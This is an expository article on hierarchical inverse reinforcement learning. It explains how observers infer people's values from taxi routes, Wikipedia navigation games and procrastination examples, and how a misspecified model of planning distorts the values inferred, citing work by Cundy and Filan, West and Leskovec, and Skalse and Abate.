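A reader can work out the sum by hand on a smaller map. It has six crossings in two columns of three. The driver starts at the top left, her passenger wants to go to B at the bottom left, and her workplace is at the bottom right. All streets are one-way. They run south in both columns, east in the top and middle rows, and west from the workplace to B.

Each move subtracts 1 from the driver's reward, there is no discounting, and β is 0.8. At every crossing she can try any of the four directions, but if no street leads that way, the car stays where it is and she still loses 1. Besides the single moves, she has one skill, "drive to work", which takes the first street east and then goes south without mistakes.

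On one trip she goes east, south, south and west, although two moves south would have taken her to B. The procedure in Cundy and Filan's paper finds the possible cuts by going through the trip one state at a time. At each state, it finds options that could have started there and produced the next part of the trip, and adds them to every list of options that leads to that state.

1. At the start, two options fit. A single move east leads to the top right crossing, and the skill leads to the workplace.
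2. At the top right crossing there is one list, "east". Adding a single move south leads to the middle right crossing, and adding the skill leads to the workplace.
3. At the middle right crossing there is one list, "east, south". A single move south and the skill both lead from here to the workplace.
4. Four lists now end at the workplace. Only a single move west continues the trip, so the procedure adds it to all four, and they reach B.

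To calculate the probability of each list, the observer needs the values of the options. At the start, going south is worth −2.85 to the driver, the skill −4.74 and a single move east −5.40. The skill's value combines −3 for its three moves and −1.74 for getting from the workplace to B. Only one direction works there, and she picks it 57 percent of the time, so she needs 1.74 tries on average. A single move east leads along the same streets as the skill but is worth less because she may make mistakes at each later crossing.

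| Options the driver may have chosen | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| east, south, south, west | 0.072 × 0.278 × 0.341 × 0.574 | 0.004 |
| east, south, skill, west | 0.072 × 0.278 × 0.341 × 0.574 | 0.004 |
| east, skill, west | 0.072 × 0.403 × 0.574 | 0.017 |
| skill, west | 0.122 × 0.574 | 0.070 |
| All four | | 0.095 |

A flat observer doesn't know about the skill, and without it the same trip has a probability of only 0.007. That probability would be 0.056 if the top right crossing, the middle right crossing and the workplace were all free to enter, so for the flat observer this one trip favours the pleasant streets by 8 to 1. An observer who knows about the skill also leans towards them, by about 3 to 1, because a detour is some evidence of a liking even in a driver with habits.

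Over many trips, the two observers grow confident in opposite conclusions. This driver passes her workplace on 38 percent of her trips. A flat planner with the same values would pass it on 11 percent, and a flat planner who found those three crossings free to enter would pass it on 54 percent. The flat observer gains an average of 0.24 nats of evidence per trip for the pleasant-streets explanation, or odds of about 110 to 1 after 20 trips. The observer who knows about the skill gains an average of 0.79 nats per trip for the true explanation. An assistant that relied on the flat observer's conclusion would take every passenger past the workplace, using four moves instead of two.

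### Results when the skills are known

Cundy and Filan made this comparison on the full grid. They chose one set of free cells as the true reward function, simulated up to five trips by a hierarchical driver, and gave the trips to two methods, BIHRL and Bayesian IRL. They also gave BIHRL the driver's skills. Bayesian IRL used a flat model of the driver that allowed for her present and future slips, so any errors it made did not come from assuming perfect driving.

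Computing the likelihood for every possible reward function would take a long time, so both methods used random sampling. The sampler starts with a random reward function and repeatedly tries a small change to it. For each change, it computes the values the driver would have and how probable her trips would be given those values. It accepts the change if the trips become more probable. Otherwise, it accepts the change with a probability equal to the ratio of the trips' new probability to their old one. The share of time the sampler spends at a reward function estimates that function's posterior probability.

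As the number of trips grew, BIHRL continued to give the true reward function a high probability, while the flat method gave it less and less. More data would therefore not have helped the flat method.

Deng and Hanna (2026), in *Intra-Option Fitted Q-Evaluation*, studied a shortcut for predicting how well a hierarchical agent will perform, in which the evaluator treats the agent as if it picks a new option at every step, although it actually completes each one. They proved that the resulting error does not shrink with more data or a more flexible model, and in a small test problem it levelled off at exactly the predicted size. In their setting the rewards are known and the evaluator stays wrong by a fixed amount. An observer inferring values can end up worse off, because more evidence also makes the wrong answer look more certain.

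### When the observer doesn't know the skills

Outside a simulation, the observer would rarely have a list of the driver's skills. One solution is to treat the option set as a second unknown and average over it:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × Σ over option sets ω of [ P(ω) × P(actions | R, β, ω) ]

The observed trips are evidence for an option set if its skills would make those trips probable. If the driver keeps approaching B from the right, wherever the passenger starts, a single skill that ends to the right of B explains all these trips.

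The difficulty is the number of possible skills. Even if every skill follows a fixed rule that assigns one action to each state, there are |A|^|S| possible rules, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. (Cundy and Filan's paper prints this as |S|^|A|, which is wrong because one action and three states allow only 1³ = 1 rule, not 3¹ = 3.) The taxi world has 6 actions and 500 states, which gives 6⁵⁰⁰ rules, or about 10³⁸⁹. The printed formula would give 500⁶, or about 10¹⁶. Since the driver could have any collection of skills, the number of option sets is 2 raised to the number of skills.

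Cundy and Filan therefore allowed only a tiny part of this space. A driver could have up to three skills, each a way of driving the best route to one cell. That cell had to be one of 16 near the landmarks, which excluded the nine in the middle of the grid. This left 697 option sets, which were equally likely under the prior. The sampler then changed the reward function and the option set together.

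With β = 0.8 for both the driver and the inference methods, BIHRL gave the true reward function a probability of 0.55 after five trips, while the flat method gave it less than 0.03. So BIHRL could largely recover the driver's values without being given her skills in advance, provided it was told roughly what kind of skills she might have.

The true reward function started with a low probability. The prior spread its weight evenly over the number of free cells. If that number can be anything from none to five, a reward function with one particular free cell starts at 1 in 150, and one with five particular free cells starts at about 1 in 319,000. Five trips were enough for BIHRL to pick out the right reward function from tens of thousands. The flat method's figure of just under 0.03 could also be higher than the prior probability. The stronger sign that the flat method goes wrong is that the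 probability it assigns to the true reward function falls as trips accumulate.

### What the sum costs

Cundy and Filan describe the computation as a serious obstacle to using BIHRL outside small worlds. Their procedure lists every cut, and they estimate that there are n^m cuts if a trip involves m landmarks, each of which skills could reach from n other states. Three landmarks with 10 starting points each would give 1,000 cuts. In principle, though, people can aim for any place. If every stretch of a 20-move trip could have been a skill, the trip would have 2¹⁹ cuts, or 524,288. The observer could drop unlikely cuts along the way, but Cundy and Filan warn that this requires great confidence in the model of the driver, since an observer with a wrong model might discard the cut that matches what the driver actually did.

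There is a way round this part of the problem, because the observer needs only the sum and not the list. The driver's next choice depends on where she is and not on which options brought her there. It is therefore enough to keep one running total for each state of the trip, the probability that she got there by the observed moves and was then free to choose again. On the small map, the total is 0.072 for the top right crossing and 0.072 × 0.278 = 0.020 for the middle right one. For the workplace it is

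0.122 + 0.072 × 0.403 + 0.020 × (0.341 + 0.341) = 0.165

Multiplying by 0.574 for the last move gives 0.095, the same as the total for the four lists. A trip of 20 moves contains 210 stretches that could each be one option, so the computation grows far more slowly with trip length than the number of ways to divide the trip.

*Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options* (Fox, Stoica and colleagues, 2017) used running totals of this kind a year earlier. Its algorithm learns skills from demonstrations in order to imitate them. It does not infer values, but it also has to account for a hidden sequence of options, which has the same structure as in BIHRL. The computing time for this step grows in proportion to the length of the demonstration and the square of the number of skills.

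Running totals do not reduce the number of option sets. The observer also has to solve the driver's planning problem again for every combination of skills and reward function, because the value of each option depends on both. Cundy and Filan say their sampler would not cope with a much larger space, such as the 150 or so unknown skills they would need to model players of a Wikipedia game. They suggest that better sampling methods and strong prior knowledge about human behaviour might help. Prior knowledge would help only if it were right, because the sum gives no weight to a skill that the prior rules out.

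### A driver built to fit the method

The taxi experiments were a favourable test for BIHRL because they supplied information that real observers lack. BIHRL analysed the trips with the same model that had generated them, so its assumptions about the driver were correct, while the flat method's were wrong. Both methods were given the fact that the unknown part of the reward consisted of at most five free cells. In the harder experiment they were also given the correct β, and the prior over skills was designed for this city.

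In the experiment with known skills, the error bars show how much the results varied between runs of the sampler, not how much they would vary between drivers with different skills or different free cells. The experiments therefore show that the flat method can fail badly on a driver of this kind, but not how often it would. Cundy and Filan measured only the probability of the true reward function, so their results don't show how wrong the favoured alternatives were. An assistant that mistook one quiet street for another would be making a much less serious error than one that sent every passenger past the driver's workplace.

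Real drivers may not behave like the simulated one. Manley, Addison and Cheng (2015), in *Shortest path or anchor-based route choice*, analysed 677,411 trips by 2,970 minicab drivers in London. The drivers' routes were on average 1.39 times as long as the shortest ones. The shortest route matched an average of only 39 percent of the road segments a driver took. The match fell with distance, from 71 percent on trips between 0.5 and 1 km to 29 percent on trips over 10 km. They also tested 18 other rules for choosing a route, such as the least travel time or the fewest turns. The most successful rule, which combined distance with the number of turns, matched 42 percent.

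Drivers concentrated on a few major roads, with just under 6 percent of London's named roads accounting for 80 percent of the roads they chose. Manley and colleagues conclude that drivers first pick prominent roads and bridges to pass, called anchors, and then build the route around them. This resembles how the simulated driver goes by way of her workplace because she knows how to get there.

The same routes could also reflect the drivers' preferences. Many of the popular roads were long and straight, while the shorter alternatives required more turns, and a driver may reasonably prefer an easy road. But drivers who simply liked certain streets should use them in both directions, and Manley and colleagues found that traffic between the same two areas spread across the roads differently depending on the direction of travel. This is consistent with drivers planning from one anchor to the next,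 though one-way streets and traffic could explain some of the asymmetry. The drivers also had satellite navigation, and nobody recorded how often they used it. Since the drivers' true preferences are unknown, the London data can show that simple flat models predict routes poorly, but not which values an observer should have inferred.

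## A test on people: finding the target in Wikipedia games

In a game, unlike in the London traffic data, researchers know which goal each player received, so they can check an observer's guess about it. In the online game Wikispeedia, a player starts on one Wikipedia article and tries to reach a given target article by clicking links, in as few clicks as possible. The player sees only the links on the current page and has to guess what lies beyond them. SNAP's *Wikispeedia navigation paths*, the public record of the game, contains 51,318 finished and 24,875 unfinished paths through a condensed Wikipedia of 4,604 articles and 119,882 links.

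### How people find their way

West and Leskovec (2012), in *Human Wayfinding in Information Networks*, analysed more than 30,000 finished games. In one of them, the player had to get from the dik-dik, a small antelope, to Albert Einstein. The player clicked on Water, Electron and Atom, found no link to Einstein, went back to Electron, and reached Einstein through Quantum mechanics. That route took four clicks, not counting the detour to Atom, but three would have been enough because Water links to Germany and Germany links to Einstein.

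This game was typical. The median path took four clicks, not counting those the player undid, and the median shortest possible path took three. The means were further apart, at 4.9 and 2.9, because some players wandered for a long time. Finished games also overstate how well people play, because players abandoned 54 percent of all games, with about one in ten giving up at each step. With back-clicks included, the median finished game took five clicks, and West and Leskovec estimate that the median would have been six if nobody had given up.

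Most paths began with a jump to a hub, an article with links to many different subjects. In games with a shortest path of three clicks, the starting article had about 30 links on average, and the first click led to an article with 80 to 100. Players then moved to articles increasingly similar to the target. West and Leskovec compared the links people clicked with links that nobody clicked. The number of links on the next page best distinguished the two groups at the start of a game, but similarity to the target was the best predictor from the second or third click onwards.

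Near the end of a game, many players seem to have preferred a simple plan to a short one. West and Leskovec sorted the articles into 14 subjects and looked at the last three articles of each game. For 12 of the 14 subjects, the most common ending stayed entirely within the target's subject. Games with this ending had an overhead (extra clicks as a share of the shortest path) 12 percent higher than the average for targets in the same subject. For the most common ending that crossed between subjects, the overhead was 18 percent lower than average. The players of the astronaut game who stayed with one colour of sphere made a similar trade, but the Wikipedia evidence is only a correlation. Weaker players may favour the simple ending because they don't know the short cuts.

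Finding short paths is not by itself evidence of hierarchical planning. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), a review of research on how people use Wikipedia, reports that simple automatic agents using only basic features of the articles do about as well as people. The comparison comes from *Automatic Versus Human Navigation in Information Networks*, another 2012 paper by West and Leskovec.

### Guessing the target from three clicks

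West and Leskovec also built a method for predicting the target from the start of a path. For each possible target, it computes how likely a player would be to make the observed clicks:

P(clicks | target) = Π over clicks of P(next page | current page, target)

P(next page | current page, target) = exp(score of the link) / Σ over all links on the page of exp(score)

The second line has the form of the Boltzmann rule, with a hand-built score in place of β × Q. The score combines features such as how similar the next page is to the target, how many links the next page has, and whether the click leads further away from the target. West and Leskovec fitted the feature weights to real games separately for each step, so the number of links can matter more at the start than later.

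The full method also uses a few features of the whole path, including the number of times the player passed over a direct link to the supposed target. The fitted weight for this feature was close to zero, although West and Leskovec had expected it to count heavily against a target, since a player who saw such a link would surely click it. They conclude that players often miss the best link in a long article because they don't expect it to be there. An observer who assumed that players consider every link on the page would wrongly rule out the true target, much as the taxi rider's observer made a similar mistake about the forgotten bicycle.

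In the main test, the method used three of a player's clicks to choose between the true target and a false one equally far from the current page. It chose correctly about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Picking the target out of all the articles is much harder. When the player was one click from the end, about 6 of the method's top 30 candidates came from the same narrow category as the target.

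### Players with skills

Cundy and Filan used the game to test whether a hierarchical model of the player would help. They fixed almost the whole reward function in advance. Each click costs the player 1, the click that reaches the target earns 20, and the discount factor is 0.9. The observer has to infer only which article earns the 20. If two candidates t and t′ are equally likely beforehand, their odds depend only on how well each explains the clicks:

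P(t | clicks) / P(t′ | clicks) = P(clicks | t) / P(clicks | t′)

Suppose a page has 26 links, the average for this network. One leads to an article that links directly to t, and the other 25 lead to articles two clicks away from t. If the player makes no mistakes later, that one link is worth −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17 and each of the others is worth −1 + 0.9 × 17 = 14.3. At β = 0.4, a flat player heading for t picks that link with probability 0.105. If all 26 links are equally good for reaching t′, a player heading for t′ picks it with probability 1/26, or 0.038. The click is therefore 2.7 times as likely from a player heading for t as from one heading for t′.

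Cundy and Filan then gave the simulated player skills for navigating to the most visited articles, headed by United States, Europe, United Kingdom, England and Earth. The player chooses among skills and single clicks with parameter β, and carries out a skill with a parameter of 3.0. At 3.0, the player in the example would pick the good link 99 percent of the time. They did not fit the 3.0 closely, because other values well above β gave similar results. The best fit to the games had about 150 skills and β = 0.4. They find that number of skills plausible, since a typical player might know one or two hundred topics well enough to navigate to them expertly and know little about the rest.

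Adding skills halved the negative log-likelihood, a measure of how badly a model fits. If a typical path had a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the flat model, it would have about 1 in 100 under the model with skills. Without skills, changing β made almost no difference to the fit.

The guesses about the target improved much less. Average accuracy rose from 62 to 66 percent, or about a tenth fewer errors. A model can get much better at predicting clicks without getting much better at inferring the goal. For example, if most players pass through the United States page whatever their target, a model with a skill for reaching that page will predict that click well, but the click is weak evidence of where they are going.

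To keep the computation manageable, Cundy and Filan dropped paths of more than 20 steps, which made up less than 0.3 percent of the data, and ignored articles with no outgoing links. They also dropped every game in which the player used the back button, because the result of going back depends on the previous page as well as the current one. This last exclusion matters most because it leaves games with fewer changes of mind than ordinary play. West and Leskovec found that players went back about once every two games, and a player who goes back has usually given up on a route. The remaining games therefore suit a model that assumes players always complete their skills.

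Even on these games, the model with skills did only about as well as a simple rule that West and Leskovec had used for comparison, which guesses the article whose text is most similar to the last page seen. Their full method was more accurate. It scores one click at a time and has no skills or subgoals, so it is closer to a flat model than a hierarchical one. It can still represent a player who looks for a hub first and related topics later, because it has separate weights for each step.

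### Skills or popular pages?

Cundy and Filan chose the skills by counting which articles players visited most, so the model with skills contained information about popular pages that the flat model lacked. This information could have raised that model's accuracy even if players have no such skills.

Later work shows how well popularity alone can identify the target. In *Extrapolating paths with graph neural networks*, Cordonnier and Loukas (2019) repeated the two-target test with several methods. Two of these were random walks that start from the last page seen and never step straight back, one of them with a bias towards links that players had often clicked. Neither walk includes a goal, a subgoal or a skill. The observer picks whichever target the walk is more likely to reach.

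| Method | Accuracy with two possible targets |
|---|---|
| Flat player (Cundy and Filan) | 62% |
| Player with skills (Cundy and Filan) | 66% |
| Plain random walk (Cordonnier and Loukas) | 50–67% |
| Random walk favouring popular links (Cordonnier and Loukas) | 77–84% |
| Hand-built features (West and Leskovec) | about 80% |
| Neural network trained on players' paths (Cordonnier and Loukas) | 82–89% |

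The rows are not strictly comparable, because Cordonnier and Loukas gave their walks the number of clicks left in the game and the samples of games differ. But a walk that only follows popular links guessed the target far better than a plain one, so popularity could well explain a gain of four percentage points. Cundy and Filan did not compare their model with a flat player who is drawn to popular pages, which they would have needed to do to rule this out.

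### A reward with one unknown

In the taxi experiments, the observer could explain a detour by inferring that the driver liked pleasant streets, and it did. The observer in the Wikipedia experiment could infer only which page was the target, because every candidate reward function gave all the other pages the same reward. If a player always went through the United States page, this observer might infer the wrong target, but it could not conclude that the player enjoyed reading about the United States. The experiment therefore shows that a model with skills predicts people's goals somewhat better when the form of the reward is known. It does not show that flat IRL inferred false values from people, or that the hierarchical method corrected any.

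An observer could run such a test on the same games by using a flat model to infer a separate reward for each article from the players' paths, then checking whether hubs receive large rewards of their own. The game does not reward players for visiting hubs, so large inferred rewards would probably be errors, but the players' aims are not fully known. West and Leskovec describe the task as using as few clicks as possible, while others who study the game describe it as reaching the target as fast as possible. A player trying to be fast might take an extra click through a familiar article, because that can be quicker than searching a long page for the best link. More than half of the games in West and Leskovec's data ended early, so many players evidently cared about other things besides the target.

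### Signs of subgoals

The strongest evidence that players plan hierarchically comes from *Characterizing Human Planning on Large, Real-World Conceptual Networks* (Lan and Mattar, 2025), which analysed more than 75,000 games, including unfinished ones. Lan and Mattar asked whether people narrow their search to one region of the network at a time, as in the laboratory studies of subgoals. For example, someone looking for Radium might search only science articles and miss a short route through Poland and Marie Curie.

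Lan and Mattar measured how often players moved between articles in the same category, adjusting for the higher rate of links between such articles. They made the same measurement for shortest paths and two simulated planners.

| Paths | Bias towards staying within a category |
|---|---|
| People | 0.13 |
| Shortest paths | −0.02 |
| Hierarchical search | 0.14 |
| Flat search | 0.06 (not clearly different from zero) |

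Both simulated planners used a form of A*, a search method that explores the most promising paths first. It judges a path by its length so far plus an estimate of the distance still to go. Here the estimate came from an article's similarity to the target and its number of links. The hierarchical planner added a level above this:

1. It divides the network into clusters of closely linked articles and picks out the 50 best-connected articles in each as local hubs.
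2. It plans a route from the starting cluster to the target's cluster.
3. Within each cluster, it searches for a path to a local hub that links to a hub in the next cluster.
4. Once it reaches the target's cluster, it searches for the target itself.

In 100 test games with a shortest path of three clicks, the hierarchical planner reached the target within ten clicks more often than the flat one, and with less searching. Its successes and failures also predicted which games people found difficult, but the flat planner's did not.

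People relied more on the number of links in the first half of a game and more on similarity to the target in the second. The hierarchical planner also relied more on similarity in the second half, but the flat planner relied on it less. People took longer per click in games where they chose articles with few links or little similarity to the target. The hierarchical planner also searched for longer in both cases, but only similarity affected the flat planner's search time. The dataset gives only the total time for each game, so Lan and Mattar could not test the more direct prediction that players pause on reaching a subgoal to plan the next stretch.

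Lan and Mattar acknowledge that players may choose hubs because they are familiar, but point out that a constant liking for familiar articles would not fade as the game goes on. It is harder to rule out that players are flat planners who are unsure which articles link to which. For such a player, a hub is a good first move because one of its many links will probably lead somewhere useful. Similarity becomes a better guide near the target, where related articles often link to each other directly. Lan and Mattar's flat planner did not represent this kind of player well. They moved 10 percent of the links at random to imitate imperfect knowledge, but the planner still had far more information about unseen pages than a real player has.

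### Subgoals without commitment

Even if players plan hierarchically, they might still differ from the players in Cundy and Filan's model. Lan and Mattar's planner usually plans toward a subgoal, but it makes a new plan at every page and takes only the first step, so it never commits to a skill and can change course after any click. Its success is therefore evidence that people use subgoals, but not that they carry out whole sequences of clicks without reconsidering.

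Bertics, Chrastil and Carlson (2026), in *Dynamic signatures of collective knowledge through navigation in a network*, looked for structure that extends over several clicks. From 70,770 paths, they took groups of 15 that passed through the same article and followed each group for five clicks to see how soon it split up. They compared these groups with simulated players who clicked each link as often as real people did, but had no memory and no target. The simulation reproduced part of the pattern, so players' routes overlap partly because people favour the same individual links. But it did not reproduce how long real groups stayed together. The rest of the pattern must depend on where players had come from or where they were going. A committed skill, a subgoal or just a target shared by several players would produce it.

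Just under half of the internet addresses in the data were used for only one game, so many players probably had little chance to practise. For this reason, Bertics and colleagues think the shared routes come mostly from people's general sense of how topics relate. But the most active tenth of addresses account for 49 percent of the paths, and 2,464 games came from a single address. Regular players may well have practised routes through the hubs, while newcomers work out each click from what they know about the world. Cundy and Filan's model gives both groups the same 150 skills and the same β.

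## How far a wrong model of planning distorts inferred values

In the Wikipedia games, adding skills to the model made players' clicks much easier to predict but their targets only slightly easier to guess. A model can even predict someone's behaviour almost perfectly and still be wrong about what they want.

### Good predictions from the wrong values

Suppose a student revises for 99 days and sits an exam on the hundredth. She finds revision dull and only wants to pass. An observer who thinks she loves revising, and predicts that she will revise every day, is right on 99 of the 100 days. An observer who knows about the exam could be right every day, but would be right on only 98 if they wrongly predicted that she would take two days off.

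The same can happen when the observers give probabilities. Suppose the first gives revision a probability of 0.99 every day, which leaves 0.01 for the exam. The second knows the date of the exam but allows a 10 percent chance each day that the student will do something else. Over the 100 days, the evidence favours the first observer's explanation, that the student loves revising, by about 140 to 1. It favours the second observer's explanation only if that observer sets the daily chance below about 5.4 percent.

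The mistake can lead to wrong predictions once circumstances change. If the student could take the exam tomorrow and be sure of passing, the first observer would expect her to keep revising. But a model can predict well even in new situations and still have the values wrong. A smoker in denial about the risks might refuse a treatment that always works and keep smoking in nearly every situation an observer could arrange, yet place no value on smoking.

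Procrastination can mislead an observer in the opposite direction, by hiding a value the person holds. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task. She values having it done at 5, the effort of doing it at -1, and each day's delay at slightly below 0. She waits eight days and does the task on the ninth.

A flat planner who valued the task this much would hardly care whether to work today or tomorrow, and would wait with probability 0.5 on each day before the last. At β = 1, a flat planner who gave the task no value would wait with probability 0.73. Each day of waiting is therefore evidence that Alice doesn't care. Another observer knows that Alice gives special weight to the present, so that effort tomorrow seems half as bad as effort today and she always expects to start tomorrow. The table shows the odds that each observer would give for the false conclusion, starting from even odds. (The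 calculation assumes that her reward arrives the day after the deadline.)

| Assumed planner | After six days | After eight days | After she does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, no special weight on today | 10 to 1 | 21 to 1 | 5.7 to 1 |
| Effort tomorrow seems half as bad | 2.6 to 1 | 3.6 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

After watching Alice finish the task, the first observer still thinks she probably doesn't care about it. The second never becomes confident about whether she does.

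### Which mismatches are harmless

These examples show that a wrong model can do harm, but not how wrong it has to be. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that misspecification may be manageable if a mostly accurate model of behaviour leads to mostly accurate values. But if a slight error in the model can lead to a large error in the values, the problem may be insurmountable in practice.

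Skalse and Abate's earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), gives an exact answer when the inferred reward function is judged by whether it is equivalent to the true one. The paper considers an observer with unlimited data, who knows how often the person takes each action in each state and finds a reward function that would produce exactly this behaviour under the assumed model. The model is robust to a mismatch with the person's actual planning if any reward function found this way is equivalent to the true one. Robustness also requires that the model can reproduce whatever the person does, and that it leads to an equivalent reward function when there is no mismatch.

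Two reward functions can be equivalent in a weak sense, if they have the same best policies, or in a strong sense, if they rank all policies in the same order. For the Boltzmann model, Skalse and Abate proved that:

- the inferred reward function has the right best policies if, in every state, the person's most likely actions are exactly the best ones, and this guarantee fails for any other kind of behaviour;
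- the inferred reward function ranks all policies correctly only if the person really does follow the Boltzmann rule, though the observer may have β wrong.

Someone who takes the best of three actions 60 percent of the time, and otherwise picks one of the other two at random, meets the weaker standard. The observer will identify the best action but wrongly conclude that the other two are equally bad. A model that assumes perfect choice is not robust to any mismatch, even by the weaker standard.

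### How strong a habit has to be

Skalse and Abate do not apply their condition to habits, but the example of the walker from the beginning shows what it implies for them. Going home by the lane is worth 8 to her, and going round the park is worth 6.2. Suppose that on some evenings she takes her old route round the park out of habit, and on the others she chooses by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 and so goes round the park on 14 percent of those evenings.

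If the habit operates on more than 42 percent of evenings, she goes round the park more often than not, even though the lane is better for her. A flat observer then infers that she prefers the park, and an assistant that acted on this would send her there every evening. If the habit operates less often, the observer overestimates how much she likes the park but still concludes that she prefers the lane.

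The taxi driver who goes by way of her workplace passed it on 38 percent of her trips on the small map with six crossings, and her most likely move at every crossing was the best one. An observer who knew how often she made each move, and who could assign any reward to any move, would therefore identify the best route correctly. But the observer in that example compared only two explanations, one with no pleasant streets and one with three pleasant crossings. Neither could reproduce her behaviour, and the false one fitted it better. Considering only a few reward functions can thus lead an observer to infer the wrong values from a mismatch in planning models that would otherwise be harmless.

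Even the observer with unlimited freedom would get the driver's other preferences wrong. At the start she goes south 55 percent of the time and east 19 percent. With β = 0.8, a flat observer infers that going east is worse by ln(0.55 / 0.19) / 0.8, or about 1.3, when it is really worse by 2. If a new toll then made the direct street worse for her by 1.5, an assistant using the inferred value would take the detour east, although the direct route would still be better.

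### When a slight mismatch causes a large error

A yes-or-no test of whether two reward functions are equivalent can't separate small errors from large ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure the distance between them. The distance is 0 if the two functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. If the distance is small, a machine that optimises the first function instead of the second can't lose much reward under the second.

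By this measure, no continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee that a small change in behaviour means a small error in the inferred values. At β = 1, a person who prefers tea to coffee by 0.01 chooses tea 50.25 percent of the time, and a person with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75 percent of the time. Their behaviour differs by half a percentage point, but their preferences are as far apart as the measure allows.

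Skalse and Abate acknowledge that cases like this are not very worrying by themselves, because they involve only rewards very close to zero. They consider it unlikely that a person would have such a reward function or that an algorithm would infer one. But they prove that the problem remains even among reward functions of a fixed overall size, because large rewards can almost cancel out and leave a person nearly indifferent.

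They also proved that an observer whose estimate of the person's discount factor is wrong, by however small an amount, can infer a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. For example, someone is offered a loan of money that is worth 89.5 to her now, and the repayment next month will cost her 100. Her discount factor is 0.9 a month, so the repayment counts as 90 and the loan is worth −0.5. An observer knows what the repayment will cost her but assumes a discount factor of 0.91, and so counts it as 91. To explain the same behaviour, the observer has to conclude that the money is worth 90.5 to her now. An assistant that used this figure with the correct discount factor would value the loan at +0.5 and take it.

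A slightly wrong model of what a person expects to happen can also distort the values inferred from her behaviour. Suppose she believes a bus is equally likely to go to the harbour or the market. If one destination is worth 1 to her and the other −1, she values the ride at 0 whichever one she prefers, so her behaviour doesn't reveal her preference. If the bus actually goes to the harbour 60 percent of the time, the ride is worth 0.2 if she prefers the harbour and −0.2 if she prefers the market. An observer who assumes she knows these odds could therefore infer a preference from a choice that doesn't reveal one. People who plan with a distorted mental map could mislead an observer in this way.

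Skalse and Abate point out that these are worst-case results. A single pair of reward functions, however unlikely, is enough to make a model fail their test. In the loan example, the sums were about 180 times as large as the difference that decided the choice. If the repayment had cost 1 instead of 100, the observer's error would have been 0.01 instead of 1. The theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show that errors of this size are common.

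### A bound on the error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they also began with a worst case. They proved that for any set of observed actions from a continuous range, a person could behave almost exactly as the observer's model predicts and still have values very different from those the observer infers. In their construction, the person has an inexplicable liking for exactly the actions the observer happened to see. For example, someone who normally prefers dial settings near 0 might greatly overvalue a tiny interval around 1, and the observer might see only the setting 1. Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice.

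They then proved a bound on the error under two conditions. The true reward function must be the only one that best explains the data under the correct model of the person. Both the person's policy and the observer's model must also be strongly log-concave. This means that if one plots the logarithm of an action's probability against the unknown reward, the curve bends downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Writing θ for the unknown part of the reward, the bound is

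average of (inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2 / c) × D

D measures how far the model is from the person's real behaviour. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's true policy and the model, averaged over the states the person visits. This divergence is the average advantage, in nats, of the true policy over the model in predicting the person's next action. Because the bound applies to the squared error, halving D reduces the largest possible error by only about 30 percent.

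The example of the habitual walker shows how useful the bound is. Here θ is the value the park adds to the longer route. The true θ is 0, and the observer considers values from 0 to 5, which limits c to at most 0.038.

| Evenings when the habit operates | Evenings by the park | D | Inferred θ | Largest error the bound allows | Route inferred to be best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 23% | 0.03 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Lane |
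| 5 in 10 | 57% | 0.50 | 2.1 | 5.1 | Park |
| 9 in 10 | 91% | 1.51 | 4.2 | 8.9 | Park |

The bound guarantees that a weak habit causes only a small error. For stronger habits it isn't useful, because it allows errors larger than any the observer could make. Her policy isn't log-concave, because the habit takes her round the park however little she likes it, so the curve levels off. But with unlimited data, the same bound holds as long as the observer's model is log-concave.

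Hong and colleagues also found in their experiments that small mismatches led to small errors. In three small grids, a simulated person could head for a distant goal or stop at a nearer, less valuable place, and the observer inferred what the goal was worth. The person either underestimated the risk of slipping off course or cared too little about the future. In a spacecraft-landing video game, the observer inferred the landing pad's location from the behaviour of simulated pilots who misjudged the controls or were still learning. In both settings, the error grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

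Ten people then attempted landings and often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a single policy to imitate all ten and gradually mixed it into the observer's model. The closer the model came to the human policy, the more accurately it located the pad. This is useful evidence because the pad's true location was known. But training one policy on all ten people blurs any habits that only one of them has.

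Each of these experiments also had only one unknown number. Log-concavity requires every choice to carry information about every unknown part of the reward, which is impossible if each street in a city may have its own value. We learn nothing from a driver's turn at one corner about how much she likes a street she can't reach from there. The condition can fail even with one unknown, as in Hong and colleagues' example of a nine-square grid where going up is best if the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

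Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues left log-concavity mostly unexamined, and that many reward functions usually fit the data equally well. They also object to measuring error by the numerical difference between two reward functions, since doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the preferences. These are good reasons not to rely on the bound in general, but where it applies, it shows that improving the model of the person limits the error.

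### When a bias reveals more

A bias can help the observer infer values if the observer models it correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of bias, such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. In 20 randomly generated decision problems, the observer had to identify the true reward function from 64 candidates. The observer was given 30 steps of behaviour and the correct model of the person. With each bias at its most favourable strength, the observer did better with a biased person than with a perfectly rational one for seven of the eight biases.

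The reason is that behaviour carries information only if it varies with the person's values. A perfect planner who prefers tea always chooses it, whether the difference is tiny or huge, while a planner who follows the Boltzmann rule chooses it more often when the difference is larger. In a simulated driving task with four possible reward functions, drivers who looked seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever they valued. The observer gave the true reward function an average probability of 0.25, no better than a guess. Drivers who looked only three steps ahead overtook by leaving the road if they cared enough about speed, and the probability rose to 0.50. (These are geometric averages.)

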